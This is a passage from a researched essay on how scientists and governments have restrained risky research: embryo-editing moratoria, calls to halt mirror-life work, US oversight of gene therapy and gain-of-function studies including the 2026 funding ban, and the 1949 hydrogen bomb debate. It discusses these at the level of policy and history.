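The organisers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, condemned his experiment but also said it was time to map out a responsible route to clinical trials. Others thought planning for trials went too far. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use. They suggested that governments commit to not allowing it for perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. No worldwide agreement followed. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

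Within months, two American start-ups were publicly pursuing embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. Both said they would first research safety. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with edited embryos. A company that wanted to go further would need Congress to lift that ban, or a clinic in a more permissive country. A voluntary moratorium would not prevent companies from moving their work abroad.

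Still, the pause did not collapse after 2018. By the end of 2025, the only confirmed births from edited embryos were the three children from He's experiment. National laws, He's prison sentence and the technical flaws that still made editing unsafe may explain much of this restraint. Few couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease need editing, because they can usually have their embryos screened instead.

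### Mirror life and its hazards

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA is right-handed. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life with all of this reversed. The first example would most likely be a bacterium.

Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to fight off a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be reversed. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either, and most existing antibiotics would probably not work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by scientists at the National University of Singapore, adds that mirror-image antibiotics would be easier to make than mirror life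 but would lose much of their effect without help from the immune system. A mirror bacterium would have fewer nutrients available to it, which might slow its growth, but a species that could live on molecules with no handedness would largely avoid this problem.

The Singapore scientists acknowledge that many of these risks are extrapolations. Confirming some of them would require making the organism. Biologists had a similar problem in 1975, but they could start with low-risk experiments in weakened bacteria. Researchers can test how immune systems react to mirror molecules, but these tests will not show how a whole organism would spread. An escape might also be impossible to reverse.

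Scientists had warned about mirror organisms as early as 1992. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation still awarded $3 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers who build synthetic cells recall starting work on a mirror cell around 2018.

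In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries called for a halt to efforts to create mirror life, in an article in *Science* published alongside a 299-page technical report. The group included biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had once hoped to help create such organisms. The group also had experts in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, whereas few people at Asilomar had known much about infectious disease. They recommended, as Chemistry World reported, that nobody create mirror organisms without "compelling evidence" that they would be safe. They set no date for reviewing this recommendation.

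The scientists gave up the goal of building a mirror organism, but work on mirror molecules continued. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no group trying to build such an organism and cited estimates that building one would take another 10 to 30 years.

### What funders and international bodies did

The response to mirror life was quick, given how distant the danger is. In February 2025, participants at a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Further meetings followed in Europe and the United States that year. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to develop rules.

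Funders have restricted mirror-life research to different degrees. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 28 July 2026 as the date the US government adopted a policy banning federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research. The ban includes the creation of mirror organisms, according to ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in that article, was disappointed that no moratorium had followed immediately.

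The American ban does not cover privately funded work. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, says that stopping the work entirely in the United States would require a new law. There is no binding international ban either. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, found little awareness of the subject among non-specialists, so legislators may not feel much pressure to act.

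### Where to stop

Few scientists defend building a mirror bacterium, but scientists disagree about the research that might make one possible. Chemists are producing larger and more complex mirror molecules, while biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch. A future laboratory could combine the two methods to build a mirror cell.

Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, makes the fullest case against early restrictions in a *Nature* commentary (Zhu, 2025). He agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but says a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins), and it is still years from success. Even if the group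 succeeds, the ribosome would make only short proteins. A whole mirror bacterium would need hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled.

Zhu also points out that mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down slowly and they provoke a milder immune response. Dozens are already in development. Mirror molecules might also store data or help break down plastic waste. He argues that banning the research now would be like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He also questions the hazard. The sugars on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in their handedness than proteins, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune reaction than isolated mirror molecules do.

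Zhu proposes instead that governments wait until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts before writing rules for mirror organisms. He believes they would still have time, because making a mirror cell from chemicals would be much harder.

Zhu knows the technical obstacles better than almost anyone, but he also has a lot to lose from restrictions. Ball (2023) reported in *Mirror-Image Life* that Zhu aimed to assemble mirror components into cell-like entities that could replicate and metabolise. Others with a stake in mirror molecules have reached similar conclusions. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes the founder of one mirror-drug company as calling most of the concerns "overblown". It also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who considers funding bans premature, so commercial interest cannot explain all the opposition.

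Participants debated where research should stop at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the published proceedings, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. A mixture of molecules that could make proteins and copy itself might become a cell once enclosed in a membrane. Other speakers expected large obstacles between a ribosome and a living cell. One speaker wanted clear milestones at which work would stop for a review, while another thought it too early even to identify measures to reduce the risk. The workshop produced no joint recommendations. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit advised by 11 of the *Science* authors, had requested and paid for the workshop, but the speakers disagreed about how serious the threat was.

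The checkpoint would work only if it left enough time to act. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues doubt that it would in their 2026 RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They expect few reliable warning signs and fear that it could already be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds. In 2026, after Zhu wrote, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Singapore scientists say it is neither mirror life nor truly alive, so it does not clearly meet Zhu's condition. They also cite a warning from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that more powerful AI could make a mirror bacterium possible sooner. They would let work on useful molecules continue but monitor it more closely as researchers combine the capabilities needed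 for a living organism.

### Why RAND would talk to China first

Zhu's laboratory is in China, beyond the reach of an American funding ban. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to start by working with other scientific powers, especially China. They recommend joint research, shared risk assessments and early agreement on norms, followed by monitoring and verification. They warn that if the United States organised only its allies, it could provoke the competition it was trying to prevent.

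They also advise the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. The race argument against unilateral restraint is weak here, because if a rival released a mirror bacterium, having another one would not protect Americans. A government might still want one if it wrongly believed it could control the organism as a weapon, and Kalra and colleagues list this among the possible motives. Secret American research could encourage that belief by suggesting there was something to gain.

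They therefore prefer openness to secrecy. They argue that the materials and skills are too widely available to hide, and that transparency would reduce the chance of one country misreading another's intentions. The case for openness is strongest for plans and risk assessments. Publishing detailed methods is harder to justify, because the UN advisers warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and easier for more people to create.

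Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, compare mirror life with atomic energy. In January 1946 six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. By then the United States had already used two atomic bombs, whereas no country yet has a mirror organism to give up.

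### Why restraint came more easily over mirror life

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Edited babies, 2015 | Mirror organisms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical state | Already working | Possible within a few years | Probably 10–30 years away |
| Expected benefit | Large, for research and medicine | Small for most couples, who can screen embryos | Almost none beyond the achievement itself |
| Who could do it | Many molecular biology laboratories | Fertility specialists working with gene editors | Nobody yet |
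| What followed | Work resumed under rules after seven months | One scientist broke the pause in 2018 | No known attempt by mid-2026 |

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but scientists' treatment of mirror life suggests that expected benefit matters a great deal. Many scientists are willing to give up mirror organisms, which have little use and are not the basis of any product. Almost none have stopped making mirror molecules, which companies are already turning into drugs, even though research on the molecules could help someone build the organism.

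The evidence may have mattered too. Several scientists who warned against mirror life in *Science* had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. Adamala and Kay gave up an ambition of their own, but they would have given up more if there had already been a working organism, investors and patients waiting for treatment.

The long delay also makes the restraint on mirror life hard to judge, because nobody can yet do what scientists writing in *Science* asked everyone not to do. Berg's colleagues, by contrast, could have continued their experiments immediately, and He Jiankui showed that one determined scientist could break the pause on edited embryos. If mirror life becomes possible to make, a single laboratory that disagrees with the rest could create it, a problem that theorists call the unilateralist's curse.

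## Committee decisions on gene therapy and gain-of-function research

Scientists who call a pause usually do it once, for a whole field. Standing committees review research one project at a time, often for decades, so their refusals can be counted. In American biology they have refused very few projects. These counts are a poor guide to how strict the committees are, because officials decide which proposals a committee sees, and researchers change or drop proposals they expect it to reject.

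### Gene therapy and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference in 1975. It advised NIH's director, who made the decisions. The guidelines it helped write covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH money for such work, including experiments funded by others. Companies without NIH funding could choose whether to follow them.

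The first guidelines, in 1976, prohibited several kinds of experiment, such as releasing modified organisms into the environment. The accidents people had feared did not happen, and NIH relaxed the rules step by step. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments and replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review.

The committee then turned to gene therapy, where the main danger is to the patient. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy with genetically altered cells, without the approval that NIH required. He lost several federal grants. NIH could punish him for work done abroad because he depended on its funding.

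In 1990 the committee approved a trial in which NIH doctors treated a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder, the first authorised attempt at gene therapy. The committee included lawyers and ethicists, and it discussed proposals in public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can legally block a trial, reviewed the same proposals in private. Many researchers thought one review was enough, and in 1997 NIH left approval to the FDA, though the committee still discussed novel trials. Two years later an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that the committee had approved in 1995. His death led to closer monitoring of trials, but the committee did not regain its role in approving them.

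In 2016 NIH limited the committee to reviewing trials only when a local oversight body asked for a review and NIH agreed that the trial raised unusual issues. Researchers submitted 275 protocols under the new rules, and the committee reviewed three. In 2019 NIH ended these reviews, renamed the committee and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies instead.

Three of the 275 trials, about one per cent, qualified for a public review, but that is not the share that were too dangerous. The FDA could still stop any of the trials. NIH had good reasons for loosening the rules, since it had decades of experience and a regulator with stronger legal powers was doing the same job. But the change reduced open discussion by people from outside the field. The guidelines themselves may soon be replaced under the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which would introduce rules for all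 biohazards, reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work and give local biosafety committees a stronger role.

### The bird flu papers

Gain-of-function research can endanger people who never agreed to take part. In nature, H5N1 bird flu sometimes kills people but rarely spreads between them. By 2011, two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. NIH had helped fund both projects.

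The biosecurity board, NSABB, saw the work only after the groups had finished it and written it up, so it could advise on publication but not on whether to make the viruses. In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In March 2012 officials called its members to Bethesda, Maryland, to read revised drafts. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, a foreign government thought one draft too risky to send by post or email.

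By then partial publication was no longer an option, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, told Undark that he found the public health case for sharing the results compelling. He also remembered sitting in an empty part of the airport afterwards, wondering what would happen if something went wrong.

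NIH's director, Francis Collins, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, both argued for publication at the meeting. They had already defended the work in a December 2011 *Washington Post* article, "A flu risk worth taking". In *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson claims that the article silenced other virologists. He is a committed opponent of the research and his claim is hard to check, but the officials' conflict of interest is plain without it. Michael Osterholm, another board member, complained to NIH after the vote that officials had designed the agenda to get the result they wanted. However, the members did have new information, because Fouchier's revised draft made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died.

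Meanwhile the researchers extended their own pause, which began in January 2012, from 60 days to a year. This was easier than it would have been for the gene splicers of 1974, because only a few laboratories worldwide did this kind of work and many depended on NIH. When the pause ended in January 2013, researchers with American funding still had to wait for new federal rules, which came out on 21 February (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

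### The funding pause of 2014

The new rules did not settle whether the experiments were worth the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Alison Galvani of Yale used records of infections among laboratory workers to estimate the danger, taking a rate of about two infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-containment laboratory. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). An infected worker might not pass the virus on, but if one did, a single chain of transmission could start a pandemic.

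Some virologists replied that Lipsitch and Galvani had misread the infection data. Kawaoka said his experiments had already proved useful by showing that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. Lipsitch doubted that such results could predict much. One mutation that had crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory later helped the same strain spread in nature, after the virus had changed in other ways.

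A run of accidents then drew attention to the dispute. In June 2014 dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, may have been exposed to live anthrax. On 1 July workers found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom at NIH. Soon afterwards it emerged that CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. That month the government dismissed NSABB's longest-serving members by email.

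Lipsitch and about 20 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July. Some wanted to call for a moratorium, but others thought that too hostile to research, and their joint statement focused on a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and hundreds signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards. An organiser of the rival statement, the Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello, argued that nobody should tell scientists what to study because nobody knows where the next good result will come from.

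In October 2014 the Obama administration went further than the Cambridge statement and stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Collins later said the pause had stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH had allowed to resume. The effects spread beyond the most dangerous work. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University said all his laboratory's research on seasonal flu had to stop, although he was not trying to create a new virus. Seema Lakdawala, now at Emory University, cut back her work on dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015. Two years later university safety officers brought police to confiscate weakened flu viruses that turned out to be harmless.

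During the pause, NSABB considered what should replace it. In 2016 it concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead if their benefits did not justify the risks. It did not list any such studies, leaving officials to identify them case by case. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department had a new review process ready.

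### Four projects in seven years

The process was called P3CO, for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. If a funding agency reasonably expected proposed work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, it had to refer the proposal to a committee in the health department. The committee's members were anonymous. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists everything they reviewed.

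| Project | Referred | Committee's judgement | What NIH did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| Transmission of bird flu in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| Flu research and surveillance centres | 2019 | Enhancement work unacceptable as proposed | Funded only the other work |
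| Unnamed project, mainly enhancement work | 2024 | Unacceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

During the funding pause, NIH had redirected the money for the two 2018 projects to safer research. The committee approved both after deciding that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. It rejected the enhancement work in the other two projects. The committee therefore does not approve proposals automatically, but four projects are very few for a process that began in 2017.

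Nobody has published how many proposals never reached the committee because funders decided they did not qualify. Most of those decisions fell to Fauci's former institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which also wanted to fund the research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined referrals in *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023). It found that agencies could interpret the referral standard subjectively and inconsistently, so the health department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*.

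In a well-known example, the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance used NIH money to fund research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In one experiment, mice given an altered virus became sicker than mice given the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that it had not sent this work for departmental review because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people. NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19, to have become it, though this does not establish where the pandemic came from. The decision not to send the work for review depended largely on how NIH, as the funder, interpreted the definition of research that needed it.

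Researchers could also avoid the committee by changing their plans. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes how an internal NIAID panel screened proposals. If the panel decided that a proposal needed departmental review, the scientists could accept the review, modify or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. Removing a dangerous experiment was a success for the system, but it would not count as a refusal.

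NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving the pathogens and toxins listed in its dual-use policies. This is not a count of projects that P3CO should have reviewed, because most work on a listed pathogen does not try to enhance it. Officials at two agencies said they would support publishing how many proposals their agencies turned down because of risk. The FDA said it had never turned one down for that reason, while ASPR had a policy of not funding gain-of-function research.

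The fourth project was probably the one that an anonymous scientist described to Undark. The scientist's team had found a part of the SARS-CoV-2 genome that often mutated and put those mutations into a weakened version of the original virus. The weakened virus then grew better in dishes and made animals sicker, though it still grew less well than the original strain. In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to find out why. NIH's reviewers liked the proposal but sent it for P3CO review over the team's objections. The team had no template and spent hundreds of hours on paperwork. The proposal was rejected in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful, so a slow committee can end a project without finding it too dangerous.

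### Experts judging their own field

Insiders had several ways to influence these reviews. Funders argued for their own projects before the board in 2012, later decided which proposals to refer, and received the committee's advice at the end. Bryce Nickels, a molecular biologist who cofounded Biosafety Now, told Undark that a group of insiders had spent years making policies meant to avoid hindering research. He thought that even scientists who wanted research to be safer had ended up proposing weak rules.

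Outsiders would have trouble judging the experiments, however. Imperiale estimated that about a dozen laboratories in the world did the most worrying work, so the people who understood it best were bound to know one another. Anonymity may protect reviewers from harassment, which many virologists have suffered since 2020, but it also prevented anyone outside the department from checking whether they had a stake in the result.

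The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is meant to fix this. Members of a new national review board must have no conflicts of interest, and the board must provide their names, although the policy does not specify that the names will be public. The same ban applies to the local committees that institutions must set up, which need at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge. The policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community but does not require it. Scientists still make the first judgement about whether their own projects are dangerous, although the national board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they answer no.

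### New rules after the pandemic

In early 2023 NSABB recommended extending review to enhancements of any pathogen that might become capable of causing a pandemic, even if it was mild to begin with. It also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. These proposals were stricter than the existing system but did not include a ban.

The Biden administration published new rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the pandemic and concern about American-funded work in Wuhan had prompted the rules, and that they covered more studies than before but fewer than a proposal from the previous year would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that attempts to recreate extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus. He found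 them clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public details of risky projects.

These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace them. His executive order also cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Researchers quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health feared that the order's vague wording would also stop useful, low-risk studies. In June NIH suspended funding for the projects it had identified. The order had allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the White House took more than 14 months.

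The science office approved the policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The work must be likely enough to produce at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

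- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier dual-use rules applied to lists of pathogens, whereas the new policy starts from consequences. That makes the second condition very important. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test drugs, which changes the species it can infect. Whether the government will fund such work depends on how much harm the adapted virus could do.

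Research that only might produce one of the outcomes can still get federal money. The scientist and the local committee assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep it from becoming prohibited research. The national board then has 90 days to advise the funding agency, or 30 days in an emergency or when national security is at stake. If a project unexpectedly becomes prohibited research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. Designing pathogens on a computer remains legal and fundable, unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

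### Did the policy take effect?

The ban applied at once, but the process for approving borderline research did not yet exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every project NIH had flagged in 2025 on hold until agencies published guidance and the national board was in place. It did not give the number of projects.

The board was due by 18 October 2026, 90 days after 20 July, and the guidance by 17 November, after 120 days. Another passage in the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, which would run to January 2027. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. A summary of the policy that the law firm Jones Day (2026) published on 17 November does not mention any guidance, and no news report of the guidance or the board had turned up by early December. The agencies may have issued documents that attracted no coverage. If they issued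 none, research that the policy allows in principle had by then been on hold for about a year and a half.

### Too strict or too weak?

The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy within days of its release. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society said that the policy defined the restricted categories broadly and that shutting down this research would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards, but wanted the government to fund facilities and training so that scientists could do the work safely in the United States.

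How much the country would lose depends on what the research has achieved, and experts disagree about that. Of the eight GAO interviewed, seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them thought only slightly. Four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. One sceptic pointed out that drug developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. GAO did not choose the eight as a representative sample, but their disagreement makes it hard to defend the experiments as obviously necessary for public health.

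Campaigners for tighter controls mostly liked the policy. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed it and understood it to prohibit both the 2011 bird flu experiments and any resurrection of the 1918 flu virus. Those who might find it too weak have two main grounds for concern, the first of which is the wording. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the policy as "a single, clear standard", but Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said that in practice it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Under one footnote, for instance, reviewers are to weigh the possible benefit of new vaccines and drugs against the harm. A board could use this footnote to approve a lot of research if it was sympathetic, or ignore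 the footnote if it was hostile.

The other concern, which also applies to the ban on mirror organisms, is that the policy mainly controls federal money.

### Beyond federal money

An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must check all its research against the policy's definitions and report each year any dangerous gain-of-function work funded with non-federal money. The policy "strongly" encourages it to stop such work but does not require it to. An organisation with no federal funding does not have to report, though it may damage its chances of getting federal money later.

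In a 2022 case, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant into the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, and the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice they infected. NIAID said the team should have consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to consult the agency. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to report such work if it met the definition, but could still go ahead with it.

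Anyone in the United States who wants to possess or work with certain dangerous pathogens, including a private laboratory, must follow the federal regulations on "select agents". In November 2021 the health department added hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus to that list. But the regulations cover only named agents, and they license most research on them instead of prohibiting it. Florida restricted gain-of-function research by state law in 2023, and members of Congress have proposed national laws. A Senate committee approved one of these, the Risky Research Review Act, in September 2024 with the support of 14 of its 15 members. The bill would have required approval from an independent board, appointed by the president, for any federal funding of research that could enhance certain pathogens, but it would not have covered purely private work.

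Other countries can make their own decisions. The scientist whose project P3CO rejected pointed out that "these rules aren't everywhere" and wondered who would do the work if Americans did not. Rejected work may move abroad, but nobody seems to have measured this in the field. American money has also had unusual influence abroad, since NIH helped fund Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam as well as Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Cutting it off could stop some foreign work that no other funder is ready to support, but it would also leave the United States with less say over any laboratory that found another funder.

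### Why politicians went further than the panels

NSABB accepted in 2016 that some experiments should not happen, and in 2023 it asked for wider review. It did not propose prohibiting a whole category of research either time. President Trump did so in 2025, after several years of pressure from Congress, mostly from Republicans. The suspension began before the details of the new policy were settled, and Trump did not wait for an expert panel to recommend it.

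The pandemic had changed the politics of gain-of-function research, although the origin of the virus remained disputed. Many virologists think that SARS-CoV-2 most likely came from animals, while other experts consider a laboratory accident in Wuhan plausible. Only one of the eight experts whom GAO interviewed said that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". None of the published sources that GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research. The possibility was enough for politicians to act. They also had to answer to voters who had lived through a pandemic, whereas the experts who met in 2012 had been considering a disaster that had not yet happened.

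Rules that a president sets without Congress can change quickly. Trump ordered the replacement of Biden's 2024 policy the day before it was due to take effect. The bioethicist Nicholas Evans, comparing Biden's policy with a federal law, said that "this policy is like smoke". A later president could also replace the 2026 ban, since Congress has not written it into law.

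## Government archives: the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons

In January 1950 President Truman rejected expert advice to hold back on the hydrogen bomb and ordered work on it to continue. Nearly 20 years later President Nixon followed advice to give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union was the rival both times, and enough Soviet documents and testimony have since come out to compare what it did with what American officials expected.

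### The report of 30 October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a far bigger weapon. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, would use a fission bomb to make deuterium nuclei fuse, and adding more deuterium could increase the explosion almost without limit. In early October Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, called for a hydrogen bomb project as large as the wartime atomic bomb project. At his request, the Commission asked its scientific advisers to consider the question.

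Those advisers formed the General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee's advice on technical matters had almost always been decisive. Its remit was also unusually broad, since the Commission asked whether the country would use a Super if it had one and what the weapon would be worth compared with fission bombs.

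Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In the part of their report on which they all agreed (General Advisory Committee, 1949), they gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They thought a bomb small enough for an aircraft might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and damage hundreds of square miles, and that a ship could carry a larger one. They doubted that the hydrogen bomb would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs, and knew of no civilian use for it. They also saw no way to do the research without building the weapon, because only a full test could show whether a design worked.

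They still supported other nuclear weapons. The same report called for more tactical atomic weapons and steps towards producing more bomb material. It also backed "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient, so some fusion research would have continued.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex saying that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets did, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They also hoped American restraint would set an example.

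Enrico Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi used even stronger language in the other annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they made renouncing it depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president declare it wrong to start developing the Super and invite other countries to pledge not to do so. Even without inspectors, they wrote, the United States would very probably detect another country's preparations once they led to a test.

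Most of these men had helped build the atomic bomb or run other large wartime projects. Their recommendation is hard to reconcile with the idea that panels rarely advise a halt because their members come from the field.

### Truman's question

The commissioners split three to two. David Lilienthal, their chairman, sent Truman a memorandum in November setting out both sides. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) wrote that he and two colleagues opposed development for the time being. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed. Dean thought a public renunciation would offer the Soviets a monopoly and have no good effect on the Kremlin. Henry Smyth, on Lilienthal's side, argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead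 at full speed.

All five accepted that the Soviets could probably develop the bomb about as fast as the Americans. They also expected to be able to detect the first Soviet test. They noted that by 1956 the Super might not greatly increase the area of Soviet territory that American bombs could destroy.

Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. They met only twice, because Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so sharply. Meanwhile, Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief supporting the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the Chiefs'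 position made sense.

Acheson had talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they expected the Soviets to follow an American example. Bundy, who became a friend of Oppenheimer's, thought neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason.

On 31 January the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes and recommended going ahead. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". This account comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. If it is accurate, Truman asked only what the Soviets were capable of, without asking what harm a delay would do or whether the two countries could check a mutual pledge.

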